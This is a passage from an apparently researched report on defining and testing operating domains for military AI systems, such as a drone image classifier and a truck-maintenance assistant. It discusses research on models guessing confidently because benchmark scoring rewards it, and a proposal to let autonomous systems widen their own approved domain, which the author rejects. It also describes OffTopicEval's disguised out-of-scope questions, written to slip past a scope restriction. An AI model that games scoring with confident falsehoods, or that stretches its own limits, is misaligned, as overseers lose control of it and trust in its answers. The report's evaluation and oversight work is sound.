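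*Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of the 2024 theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 theory builds. The 2024 theory defines a "fact" as anything contained in the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theory avoids this by defining errors separately, though it still assumes that the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make hallucination worse.

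### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident guesses persist because of how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model maximises its expected score by always answering. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

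They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. This is the rule a·b − (1 − a)·c > v from the previous section, with a benefit b of 1, a penalty c of 9 and a fallback value v of 0.

The arithmetic is correct, but a survey of benchmarks can't show how closely developers follow them in training. An older experiment gives more direct evidence that scoring shapes this behaviour. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, Meta's seven-billion-weight model, on multiple-choice questions under two scoring schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for declining to answer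 and the other gave 0.

A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than the −3 for declining under the first scheme but worse than the 0 under the second. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first scheme moved towards random guesses, and the model trained under the second moved towards declining. Llama 2 is long out of date, but a developer who scores a refusal as harshly as an error still creates the same incentive to guess.

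### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Kang and colleagues also found that a model learns a kind of default answer from its fine-tuning examples. When a question is familiar from pretraining, fine-tuning can build on links the model already has between the question and its answer. When a question is unfamiliar, those links are largely missing, but the model can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. It then gives similar answers to new questions that are unfamiliar.

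To test this, researchers changed only the labels on unfamiliar training examples. In one version, half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions had the answer B and half had C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions drifted towards an even split between B and C, whichever option was right. In another version, they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to new unfamiliar questions. A control model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, assigned at random to familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its tendency to decline didn't depend on how familiar a question was.

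Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how much fine-tuning on new facts damages a model's existing knowledge. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if no attempt produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

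The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When all the training examples were unknown facts, its accuracy on separate test questions was 37.5% at the best stopping point, when it had learned few of them, and 25.8% once it had learned them all. Over the same period, its accuracy on facts that the original model had reliably got right fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm also spread to other kinds of question, so learning where obscure places are could encourage false answers about who founded an organisation.

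Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of this. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" in a mixture that was half known and half unknown. At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and was right on 61.8% of those, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% and right answers from 43% to 36%.

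An organisation could easily repeat the harmful version with the maintenance assistant by collecting a few thousand questions about rare equipment, pairing each with an exact figure, and training the model until it reproduced every figure. Together, the two experiments suggest that this training would also encourage the model to give exact figures for equipment not covered in the questions.

Each experiment used a single language model, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only short factual questions. Still, they report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 applied the lesson by keeping their fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later research in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. In a maintenance assistant, a torque figure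 from one vehicle might then appear in an answer about another.

According to Kang and colleagues, a model tends to produce nonsense when a question is unlike its fine-tuning examples, and plausible falsehoods when the question resembles those examples but concerns facts missing from pretraining. A mechanic will notice nonsense, but a question about a gearbox the model doesn't know, phrased like the approved questions, will probably get a plausible falsehood that is harder to notice.

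### A familiar name and an unfamiliar question

Some models decline questions, and researchers have partly traced how one does so. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable approximation of the model from "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features raise or lower one another's activity. They then altered features in the real model to check whether its output changed as predicted.

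When researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, an invented or at least obscure name, the model apologised and said it could find no such sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

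This model declines by default, but recognizing the subject of a question turns that default off. This causes errors when the model has learned a name but not the answer to the question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because of his name, and they held back the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined instead. Without this intervention, it had declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

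A maintenance assistant might have the same weakness. The name of a widely used truck would appear often in public text, but the setting for a part fitted only to its military version might not appear at all. If the mechanism works in the same way, the model would decline a question about an obscure vehicle more readily than one about an obscure detail of a well-known vehicle. The second kind of question is probably more common in a workshop.

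That extrapolates from a few examples in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. They had to alter features very strongly to change the output, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

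There is some evidence of a similar gap in another model. The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has an internal signal for whether a question has an answer, and that this signal is separate from the model's tendency to decline. If that is right, a model can contain evidence that it should decline and still answer. One forum post about a small model is weak support, but the result fits the Karpathy example, in which the means of declining were present but something else suppressed them.

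### Step-by-step reasoning on new combinations

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Because the same steps can apply to many problems, this can sometimes extend a model's competence beyond the examples in its training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. One difficulty is that the model receives the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

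Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, examined where such reasoning stops working. They trained models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the training covered. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. Another shifts the letters one position to the left, giving PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in turn, and the model must write the intermediate result and then the answer.

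On pairs of operations that had appeared in training, the models got the whole chain right every time. The researchers then removed one pair from the training data, the left shift performed twice, and kept the other three. The training data still included the left shift many times in combination with the other operation, yet the models got the whole chain right in only 0.01% of the new puzzles. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three and five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

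The written steps were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. On the missing pair, the models always wrote correct intermediate steps but almost always gave a wrong answer. Other models were trained on the two different operations in one order and tested on the reverse order. They wrote wrong steps every time but still gave the right answer every time, because the order does not affect the final result. A mechanic who checks an assistant's reasoning before trusting its conclusion could therefore accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

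Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem that the expected error on new problems is at most the training error, plus 2BΔ, plus a small term for sampling. B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the new problems differ from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. This upper limit can't show that a model will fail, because the actual error may be lower. For a pair of operations that never appeared in training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2B, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed B anyway. Their case therefore depends on the experiments.

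Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, on nothing but letter puzzles. They found similar trends after fine-tuning two general models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on the same puzzles. Both general models are small by current standards, and the puzzles were deliberately unlike their earlier training. The experiments therefore don't establish how the largest current models behave on ordinary problems, where they can draw on far more varied training. DeepSeek-R1's success at counting letters is a reason to expect them to do better than 0.01%.

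When the researchers added examples of the missing operations, amounting to roughly 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, the models quickly learned to handle them. A tester may therefore be able to close such a gap with little extra data, but only after discovering which combination is missing.

### Whether a model trained on most public text has an outside

Someone who favours large general models could object that much of this is becoming irrelevant. Training data drawn from a large part of the public internet covers medicine, law, lorries and missiles, in many languages and styles. If almost nothing is unlike that data, an operating domain has hardly anything left to exclude.

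A model would still make errors even if every question came from the same distribution as its training text, which is what the lower bound of Kalai and colleagues assumes. A torque setting that appears in only one document is inside that distribution, and the model may well get it wrong. Wider training adds both common and rare facts, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the share that appear only once.

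Defence work also involves facts that are missing from a model's training data. The manual for a classified radar is not on the public internet, so a model can't have learned from it unless someone with access supplied it. The model will have learned from articles about similar radars, which give it the vocabulary for a convincing answer. Other facts are missing because they are new. If the army changes the torque setting for a wheel after a series of accidents, a model trained before the change will give the old setting. That answer was correct when training ended, so it would pass a test written in the same period.

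A new sensor can change every picture the image model receives. A thermal camera records heat, so a tank with a warm engine may be the brightest object in winter and hard to see against hot sand. A network learns little about this from ordinary photographs, even millions of them. Much smaller changes can also take a model outside its competence, as Guérin and colleagues found when they brightened their test pictures.

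Combinations of conditions are harder to cover than single conditions. Twenty types of vehicle, ten kinds of terrain, six kinds of weather, five kinds of camouflage and four viewing angles make 24,000 combinations. A collection of 100,000 pictures contains about four of each on average, and real collections are so uneven that many combinations will have none. A network can often apply what it learned about tanks in one place to tanks in another, so it does not need a picture of every combination. But the letter puzzles show that this can fail, and nobody can tell whether it will from a list of the individual conditions in the training pictures.

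Broad training helps with facts that many documents repeat, and large models seldom get those wrong. It also helps with badly worded questions. If a mechanic misspells a part's name, or describes a noise instead of naming a fault, a large model will usually identify the right subject, while a narrow program that had seen only correctly worded questions might fail. But identifying which setting the mechanic wants doesn't supply the figure if it never appeared in the training text.

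## Writing the operating domain down

Because a model often answers whether or not it has the knowledge, the people responsible for it must decide in advance which inputs it may handle. They can write that decision down in six steps:

1. State the decision that the system supports.
2. List the permitted tasks and users.
3. List the conditions, with a measurable range for each.
4. Name the exclusions.
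5. Settle borderline cases and record the reasons.
6. Assign a fallback to each way of leaving the domain.

The decision comes first because it determines how accurate the system has to be. Rearranging the earlier rule for when a system should answer gives the lowest acceptable accuracy:

a > (v + c) / (b + c)

Here b is the benefit of a correct answer, c the harm from a wrong one and v the value of the fallback. Suppose v is zero. If the image model's labels only tell an analyst which pictures to open first, and c is four times b, the model must be right more than 80% of the time. If the labels go straight onto a target list, and c is 99 times b, it must be right more than 99% of the time. The model might be right more than 80% of the time even in haze, but less than 99% of the time even in sunshine, so whoever sets the permitted weather must first settle what the labels are for.

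Anything not on the permitted list is already out of domain, but naming the most likely exclusions is still useful because it warns users about likely mistakes and gives testers inputs to try.

### What official documents require

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for the ministry's own staff, uses the term "operational design domain", which comes from driving. It warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside that domain or guarantee that it will be error-free inside it. Staff must define the operating context clearly and explain it to operators and risk owners. They must also limit the system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function, and define a suitable response to reasonably foreseeable inputs from outside the domain.

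Under the directive, staff "should", rather than "must", identify the domain for software that only handles information, such as the maintenance assistant. This makes little practical difference because the duty to define the operating context covers every AI component. Ordinary office tools are exempt if the risk from their output is low. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions it was designed for and those of military use, and test how far performance drops.

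The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a non-binding white paper by a working group from industry, universities and defence ministries. In its development process, engineers describe the domain when they write the requirements for the AI component, before they collect any data. JSP 936 instead defines the approved domain as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance, which is known only after testing.

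An organisation can draft the operating domain from the mission, use the draft to plan data collection and testing, and then approve only the conditions in which the results were good enough. It should keep the draft, because comparing it with the approved version shows what the mission needs that the system cannot yet do.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets similar limits without using the term. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. The commander's and operator's intentions may extend beyond the conditions that were tested, but the directive separately requires commanders to use such weapons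 in a manner consistent with their testing and approval.

Asking the operator works only if the operator has time to reply. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. In a fast engagement, stopping might be such a system's only practical fallback.

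Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the maintenance assistant, which is not part of a weapon, or to an image model that only sorts pictures for an analyst. It would apply to a weapon system that used the same model to identify possible targets. The exact boundary is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. All these provisions come from the January 2023 text, so a programme office should check whether the update that President Trump ordered has replaced it.

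None of the three documents provides a full checklist of conditions. Two standards for automated driving come closer: PAS 1883 (BSI, 2020) and ISO 34503 (2023). Both group conditions under scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). ISO 34503 also covers the format of the written definition, which should make different developers' domains easier to compare. These three headings suit the image model fairly well, though a defence user has to add one for what an opponent might do. They help much less with a language model, whose most important limits concern subject matter.

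### The image model's domain

Suppose that a brigade uses the image model on pictures from its drones. A simpler program finds objects about the size of a vehicle, and the model labels each one. The decision is which pictures an analyst should open first. The only task is to label vehicles as tanks, armoured carriers, trucks or cars, and the only users are analysts who have taken a course on the model's known errors. The conditions might look like this:

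| Condition | Permitted range | Check in use | Fallback on exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One named daylight colour camera at full resolution | Camera code stored with each picture | Analyst searches the pictures without labels |
| Altitude | 300 to 1,200 m above the ground | Altimeter and terrain map | Drone operator changes height and repeats the pass |
| Viewing angle | Up to 30° from straight down | Angle sensor on the camera mount | Drone operator repeats the pass |
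| Weather | No falling rain or snow; visibility of at least 5 km | Weather report less than an hour old | Brigade waits, or analyst searches without labels |
| Light | Sun at least 15° above the horizon | Time and position | Analyst uses a thermal camera |
| Terrain | Farmland, grassland, roads and villages | Land-cover map | Analyst searches forest, city and desert without labels |
| Season | May to September, with no snow on the ground | Date and a daily look at the pictures | Analyst searches without labels |
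| Vehicle types | T-72, T-80 and T-90 tanks; BTR-80 carriers; two- and three-axle trucks; passenger cars | Analyst looks at the labelled object | Analyst records "unknown" and asks a recognition specialist |

The operating domain excludes night pictures, boats, aircraft, and any judgement about which side a vehicle belongs to. Analysts must also examine the picture themselves before copying a label into a target list or a count of enemy strength.

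Some conditions interact, as altitude and camera tilt do. At distance R, each pixel of a camera with pixel width p and focal length f covers a width of about R × p / f. With pixels 4 micrometres wide and a 50-millimetre lens, a pixel covers 9.6 centimetres from 1,200 metres straight up, and a tank 7 metres long spans about 73 pixels. If the drone stays at that altitude but the camera tilts 30° from vertical, the distance grows to 1,200 / cos 30°, or 1,386 metres, and the tank spans at most 63 pixels. At 60° it spans at most 36.

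The brigade could therefore also require at least 60 pixels for a 7-metre vehicle seen side-on. This would cover a change of lens, which the altitude limit does not. The brigade would still need the limit on viewing angle, because a tank looks different from the side however many pixels it fills.

Whether a borderline picture is inside the domain depends on the decision its label will inform. A picture of a burnt-out tank is inside, because the analyst should open it anyway and will see that the tank is a wreck. If the labels were used to count working tanks, the same picture would have to be outside. A picture of a tank on a transporter is outside, because their combined shape matches neither of the listed vehicles, and the analyst labels it by hand.

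The table cannot usefully include a limit on camouflage, such as a rule that vehicles must be at least 80% visible, because nobody can measure how much of a tank is showing until someone has found it. The brigade can instead restrict what people conclude from the output. An analyst may use a label as a reason to open a picture, but may not treat the absence of labels as evidence that a field is empty.

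### The maintenance assistant's domain

The assistant helps a mechanic decide what work to do next on a truck in the workshop. Its users are mechanics who are qualified on that truck and have the manual within reach.

| Item | Inside the domain | Fallback on exit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle models | Three named trucks, each identified by variant and serial-number range | Manual for the other vehicle |
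| Manual editions | The edition in force for each variant, with amendments up to a stated date | Publications clerk supplies the current pages |
| Question types | Finding a procedure, explaining a step, reading a fault code, or quoting a setting, capacity or part number | Workshop supervisor |
| Languages | English | Supervisor who speaks the mechanic's language |
| Form of answer | Every figure accompanied by the manual's edition and page | Mechanic looks the figure up |

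The forbidden topics are medicine, law, weapons and ammunition, modifications to the vehicle, and the movements or readiness of units. The fallback for each is a person with the relevant job, such as a medic or an armourer. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence likewise says that staff should identify alternative sources of information where AI advises an operator.

Most of the table is easy to apply, because software can compare a serial number with a range or an edition with a list. The question types and forbidden topics are harder, because subjects have no scale. An altitude range of 300 to 1,200 metres clearly includes 900 metres and every other value in between. No instrument measures how medical a question is, and a single question can belong to two subjects at once. A longer definition doesn't solve this, because people can interpret the added words differently too.

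Examples work better because readers can compare a new question with ones already settled. The useful examples are close to the domain's boundary, and each needs to explain why the question falls inside or outside it. Otherwise, readers can't tell which feature of the question decided the answer.

| Question | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How do I disarm the fire-suppression system before welding near the engine? | Inside | The manual gives the procedure, and a mechanic who gets no answer may weld with the system armed. |
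| Brake fluid has splashed into my eye. What do I do? | Inside for the manual's own first-aid warning, outside for anything more | The warning is approved text and the mechanic needs it at once. The assistant quotes it and tells the mechanic to call a medic. |
| We have run out of the specified bolt. Can I use a stronger grade? | Outside, unless the manual lists a substitute | A stronger bolt can be more brittle or may overload the part that it holds. An engineer has to decide. |
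| The brakes are pulling to one side. Can I drive 40 km back to base? | Outside | The question asks someone to accept a risk, which is the supervisor's job. The assistant may quote the manual's limits for taking a truck off the road. |
| What is the wheel-nut torque for the Mark 2? (The approval covers Marks 1 and 3.) | Outside | The model may well produce a figure, but nobody has tested it on the Mark 2, and the mechanic could not tell a wrong figure from a right one. |

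In these rulings, the source of the answer matters more than the subject. The assistant may repeat approved text but not go beyond it, whether the subject is medicine or bolts. A developer who wrote a list of forbidden words would get several of these cases wrong, because "disarm" and "eye" sound more dangerous than "wheel-nut torque".

The Mark 2 question is the hardest to catch because it is a near out-of-domain input that differs from a permitted question by a single digit. A written domain that lists the permitted variants excludes it without any need for judgement, whereas a domain defined only as "our trucks" would leave it unclear whether the question is allowed.

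Five examples still cannot represent everything that mechanics will ask. A real domain needs several examples on each side of every unclear boundary, and somebody with the authority to add rulings as new questions arrive. Even then, two careful people will sometimes disagree, and an organisation that can't accept any disagreement should limit the assistant to finding pages in the manual.

### Changing the domain during operations

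In its white paper, the European Defence Agency contrasts civil aviation, where regulation keeps the operating domain largely static, with war, where an opponent hides and deceives. In its example, an enemy covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and a model that used to detect them starts to miss them. The air force needs to retrain the model before the next mission, but repeating the original approval process could take too long. The agency calls for a new procedure that weighs safety against the aims of the mission, and acknowledges that this procedure has yet to be developed.

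The white paper describes the military domain itself as dynamic, which conflates the domain with the conditions the system operates in. An enemy can change those conditions overnight, but only the approving organisation can change the domain. If the domain changed whenever the conditions did, the system could never be outside it.

Under Directive 3000.09, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Officials conduct this review before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The directive exempts some categories, such as certain supervised defences against missile attack, and allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review when there is an urgent military need. It also requires evidence that developers can reprogram the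 weapon quickly. A force might therefore retrain a weapon overnight but still have to wait for approval or a waiver.

A reasonable compromise is to make the domain easier to narrow than to widen. A commander who hears about the vegetation can exclude wooded sites that evening without a test, because the decision only reduces reliance on the model, though it gives analysts more work. Restoring those sites requires evidence, and the approving authority can save time by agreeing in advance which tests a retrained model must pass. These should include tests on the vehicles that the old version already recognised, because retraining can make a model worse at tasks it previously did well.

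The white paper also lists as a research question when an autonomous system should be allowed to extend its own domain without direct human intervention. Allowing this would remove most of the point of having a domain. The domain records what people have agreed to rely on, and if the system can change that limit, they have no assurance about what it will do next.

### Faults in a written domain

Some domains are too vague to test. "Supports vehicle maintenance under normal conditions" would let a supplier choose which questions to count. A sign of this fault is that two people sort the same inputs differently, and an organisation can measure it before building anything. Give both people the draft and 100 sample questions. Suppose that each places 80 inside the domain and that they agree on 90. That sounds good, but two people who sorted at random in those proportions would agree on 0.8 ×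 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The ten disputed questions are more useful than the score because each shows where the draft needs another ruling.

The opposite fault is a domain so narrow that people work around it. Every condition excludes some inputs, and a team that approves each condition separately may not notice how little remains. If the image model's domain has eight conditions and each independently holds 90% of the time, all eight hold together only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The true share would probably be higher because real conditions overlap. Rain and poor visibility, for example, tend to occur together.

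In the workshop, the signs are frequent refusals followed by a reworded question, or a sudden drop in use while mechanics consult their phones. The most dangerous workaround is to enter a false detail. A mechanic who needs a setting for the Mark 2 may type "Mark 3" to get an answer. The log will record an ordinary question from inside the domain, so the organisation will have no record that the restriction was bypassed and no measure of the risk. The remedy is to find which limit causes the most refusals and test whether the domain can safely include the inputs it excludes.

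Another fault is a condition that nobody can observe in use, such as the rule about how much of a tank is visible. The fault shows when nobody can name the instrument or person that would notice the condition no longer holds. Sometimes a measurable substitute exists, such as pixel count for "enough detail". But a substitute can miss the real problem. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues failed on noisy images while its recorded position stayed inside the approved cone. A written domain should therefore state what each substitute does not detect, so that the people planning supervision know what they still need to monitor.

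Finally, developers may copy the domain from the training data. A permitted altitude of 312 to 1,187 metres is suspicious because no mission has such limits. These are probably the lowest and highest altitudes in a set of pictures. Copying hides any mismatch between the data and the mission, such as when all the pictures come from summer exercises but the brigade deploys in November. It also hides sparse data, since the extremes may come from a single flight, leaving the developers with almost no evidence for some of the permitted altitudes.

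JSP 936 puts the domain before the data. The UK Ministry of Defence wants staff to check that data are relevant to the intended behaviour in the domain and drawn from across the range of possible inputs. Staff can do this only if the domain has already been defined. Missing data can still be a good reason to approve a system for less than the mission needs. The aviation engineers who excluded take-offs below sea level stated the exclusion openly and assigned those take-offs to another part of the component. A brigade without winter pictures can do the same by approving the image model for summer only, recording winter as an unmet need, and planning to have enough analysts to work without the model from October.

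## Testing inside the domain and at its boundary

After an organisation drafts an operating domain, testers must check whether the system performs well enough inside it and whether it declines inputs from outside. These need separate tests because a system can pass one and fail the other. A maintenance assistant that refused everything would decline all outside questions but be useless, while one that correctly answered every question about the approved trucks might also answer questions about medicine when it should decline them.

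### The number of trials

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of the inputs inside its domain. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out a failure rate of p or more, with 95% confidence, if that chance is at most 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

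n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a small value p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, so showing a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many. The image model would need 14 correct labels in a row to show the 80% accuracy required for sorting pictures, and 299 to show the 99% required for a target list.

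Passing 299 trials without a failure supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than 1% of the time. At that confidence level, a system that fails 1% of the time would still pass about one time in twenty. A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. The supplier therefore needs a system much better than the requirement, or a longer test that tolerates some failures. The same claim takes 473 trials if one failure is allowed and 628 if two are. Testers must fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials after each failure gives a weak system extra chances to pass.

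Wrong answers and false rejections are both failures inside the domain. They do different kinds of harm, so testers should count them separately and set a limit for each.

### Sampling and splitting by condition

The formula assumes that testers draw inputs at random from those the system will receive in service, that the trials are independent, that the testers know the right answers, and that they test the same version people will use. Random sampling and independence are the hardest of these conditions to meet in defence work.

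Suppose testers take 30 pictures from each of ten drone passes. The pictures within a pass show the same vehicles in the same light, so if the model gets one right, it will probably get the next one right too. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per pass and ρ is the correlation between results within a pass. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 pictures give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above roughly 14%. Testers of the maintenance assistant would have the same problem if they wrote ten questions and reworded each one 30 times.

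A system can also get a perfect overall score when testers have barely covered an important condition. If 15 of 299 test pictures show villages, success on all 15 rules out only failure rates above 18% in villages. This uncertainty may not matter until the fighting moves into a village. Testers should therefore run enough trials in each important condition and report the results for each separately.

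The number of test questions grows quickly. The maintenance assistant covers three trucks and four types of question, which makes 12 groups and, at 299 trials each, 3,588 questions. Even with that many, if the true failure rate were 1% in every group, there would be a 46% chance that at least one group would pass by luck. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 545 trials per group.

Testing every combination of conditions is usually impossible. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, says comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. In the earlier example, testing all 24,000 combinations of vehicle, terrain, weather, camouflage and viewing angle with 299 pictures per combination would take more than 7 million pictures.

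Testers can instead cover every pair of conditions. With 20 vehicles and 10 kinds of terrain, this takes at least 200 pictures, because each picture shows one vehicle on one kind of terrain. This could reveal that the model fails on a particular truck in forest. It could still miss a failure that occurs only in forest, in rain and from one angle, and one picture of each pair gives little evidence of how often the model fails.

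### The Pentagon's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how testers should examine AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department buys. It comes from the office that checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions. Its most useful rule is that testers must share one set of test data with developers but keep a second, independent set that the developers never see, so a supplier can't tune a model to it. The independent set must represent operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include out-of-distribution examples.

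The manual also tells testers to define the operational space and gather evidence on performance across all of it. They must identify environmental features that could push the system outside its expected limits and choose test cases that include them. They must also measure how often the system performs unintended tasks, and how well users can predict its actions once it leaves its expected performance envelope. A programme that did all this would learn a good deal about how the system performs inside and outside its domain. But the manual leaves the required performance to each programme's requirements, so someone still has to choose an acceptable failure rate and work out the number of trials.

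The manual was apparently still in force in mid-2026. In July, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included it and showed no amendment or related memo. Its practical force is less certain, because the department's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive a procedure that appears only in the manual, such as the independent data set. The board can't waive the statutes that the manual cites as the basis for the test director's authority.

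The manual would cover the image model but not the maintenance assistant, because it excludes generative AI, which produces text or pictures. According to the manual, an update will follow once test procedures for generative AI have matured. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, also lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development.

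ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reported in March 2026 that the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had asked companies for software to test newly released models. They also asked for benchmarks tied to particular missions, with clear scoring and some resistance to gaming.

In August Kane and Chaudhry complained that the department had increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. A programme office that has to approve a language model this year will probably have to design most of the test itself.

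### Out-of-scope advice in regulated software

Makers of medical and financial software have a similar problem, and one of their approaches suits the maintenance assistant well. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists harmful or out-of-scope advice as one of six risks that each need their own tests. The category includes any advice beyond a feature's declared function, even if the advice is correct. For example, if an assistant built to explain how to configure clinical-research software answers a question about treatment, even a good answer is a failure because the assistant wasn't approved to give it.

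Zhou's test for this risk is a set of questions about the forbidden subjects. For each question, testers write down in advance whether the system should refuse, redirect the user or offer a permitted alternative. They test the scope gate alone and then the whole system. They repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its reference documents change, checking whether refusals have weakened but not requiring identical wording. They keep adding questions because a fixed set becomes outdated.

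Zhou suggests that software could recognise many refusals by their wording. This is easy to do, but it can misclassify replies. An assistant might apologise that it can't give medical advice and then recommend a dose, and a simple search for an apology would count this as a refusal. A person, or a more thorough program, needs to check whether the reply contains the forbidden answer.

Zhou drew the framework from earlier literature and experience with a single product, so it is a sensible way to organise tests but has not been proven to prevent failures. It also provides no estimate of how often current language models stay in scope.

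### The design of OffTopicEval

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) describe the largest attempt to measure this. They gave each language model 21 system prompts, each of which turned it into a different assistant. One answered basic banking questions, another helped people book hotels, and another dealt with human resources questions. Each prompt described the assistant's job, what it could and could not do, and how it should reply to anything else.

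The researchers then asked three kinds of question:

- **Permitted questions.** Each assistant received 50 in each of three languages: English, Chinese and Hindi. Three people had to agree that a question belonged in the domain.
- **Direct outside questions.** These were 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a well-known collection of exam questions on subjects from anatomy to law, and their translations.
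- **Disguised outside questions.** These were the same 3,351 questions, rewritten for each assistant to resemble permitted requests.

The score combines the share of permitted questions that a model accepts, A, with the share of outside questions that it refuses, R. R is the plain average of the refusal rates on direct and disguised questions, and the score is the harmonic mean of A and R:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

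OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of the permitted questions in English. It refused 98.38% of the direct outside questions and 63.35% of the disguised ones, so R, the average of these two rates, is 80.87%. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and R, 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87), or 89.04. A harmonic mean is low when either input is low, so a model can't earn a good score by refusing everything or by answering everything.

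### Baseline results

The table gives the English results for some of the models before Lei and colleagues tried any remedies. Rates are rounded to one decimal place. The first five models are closed, meaning their developers offer them only as a service, and the last four are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

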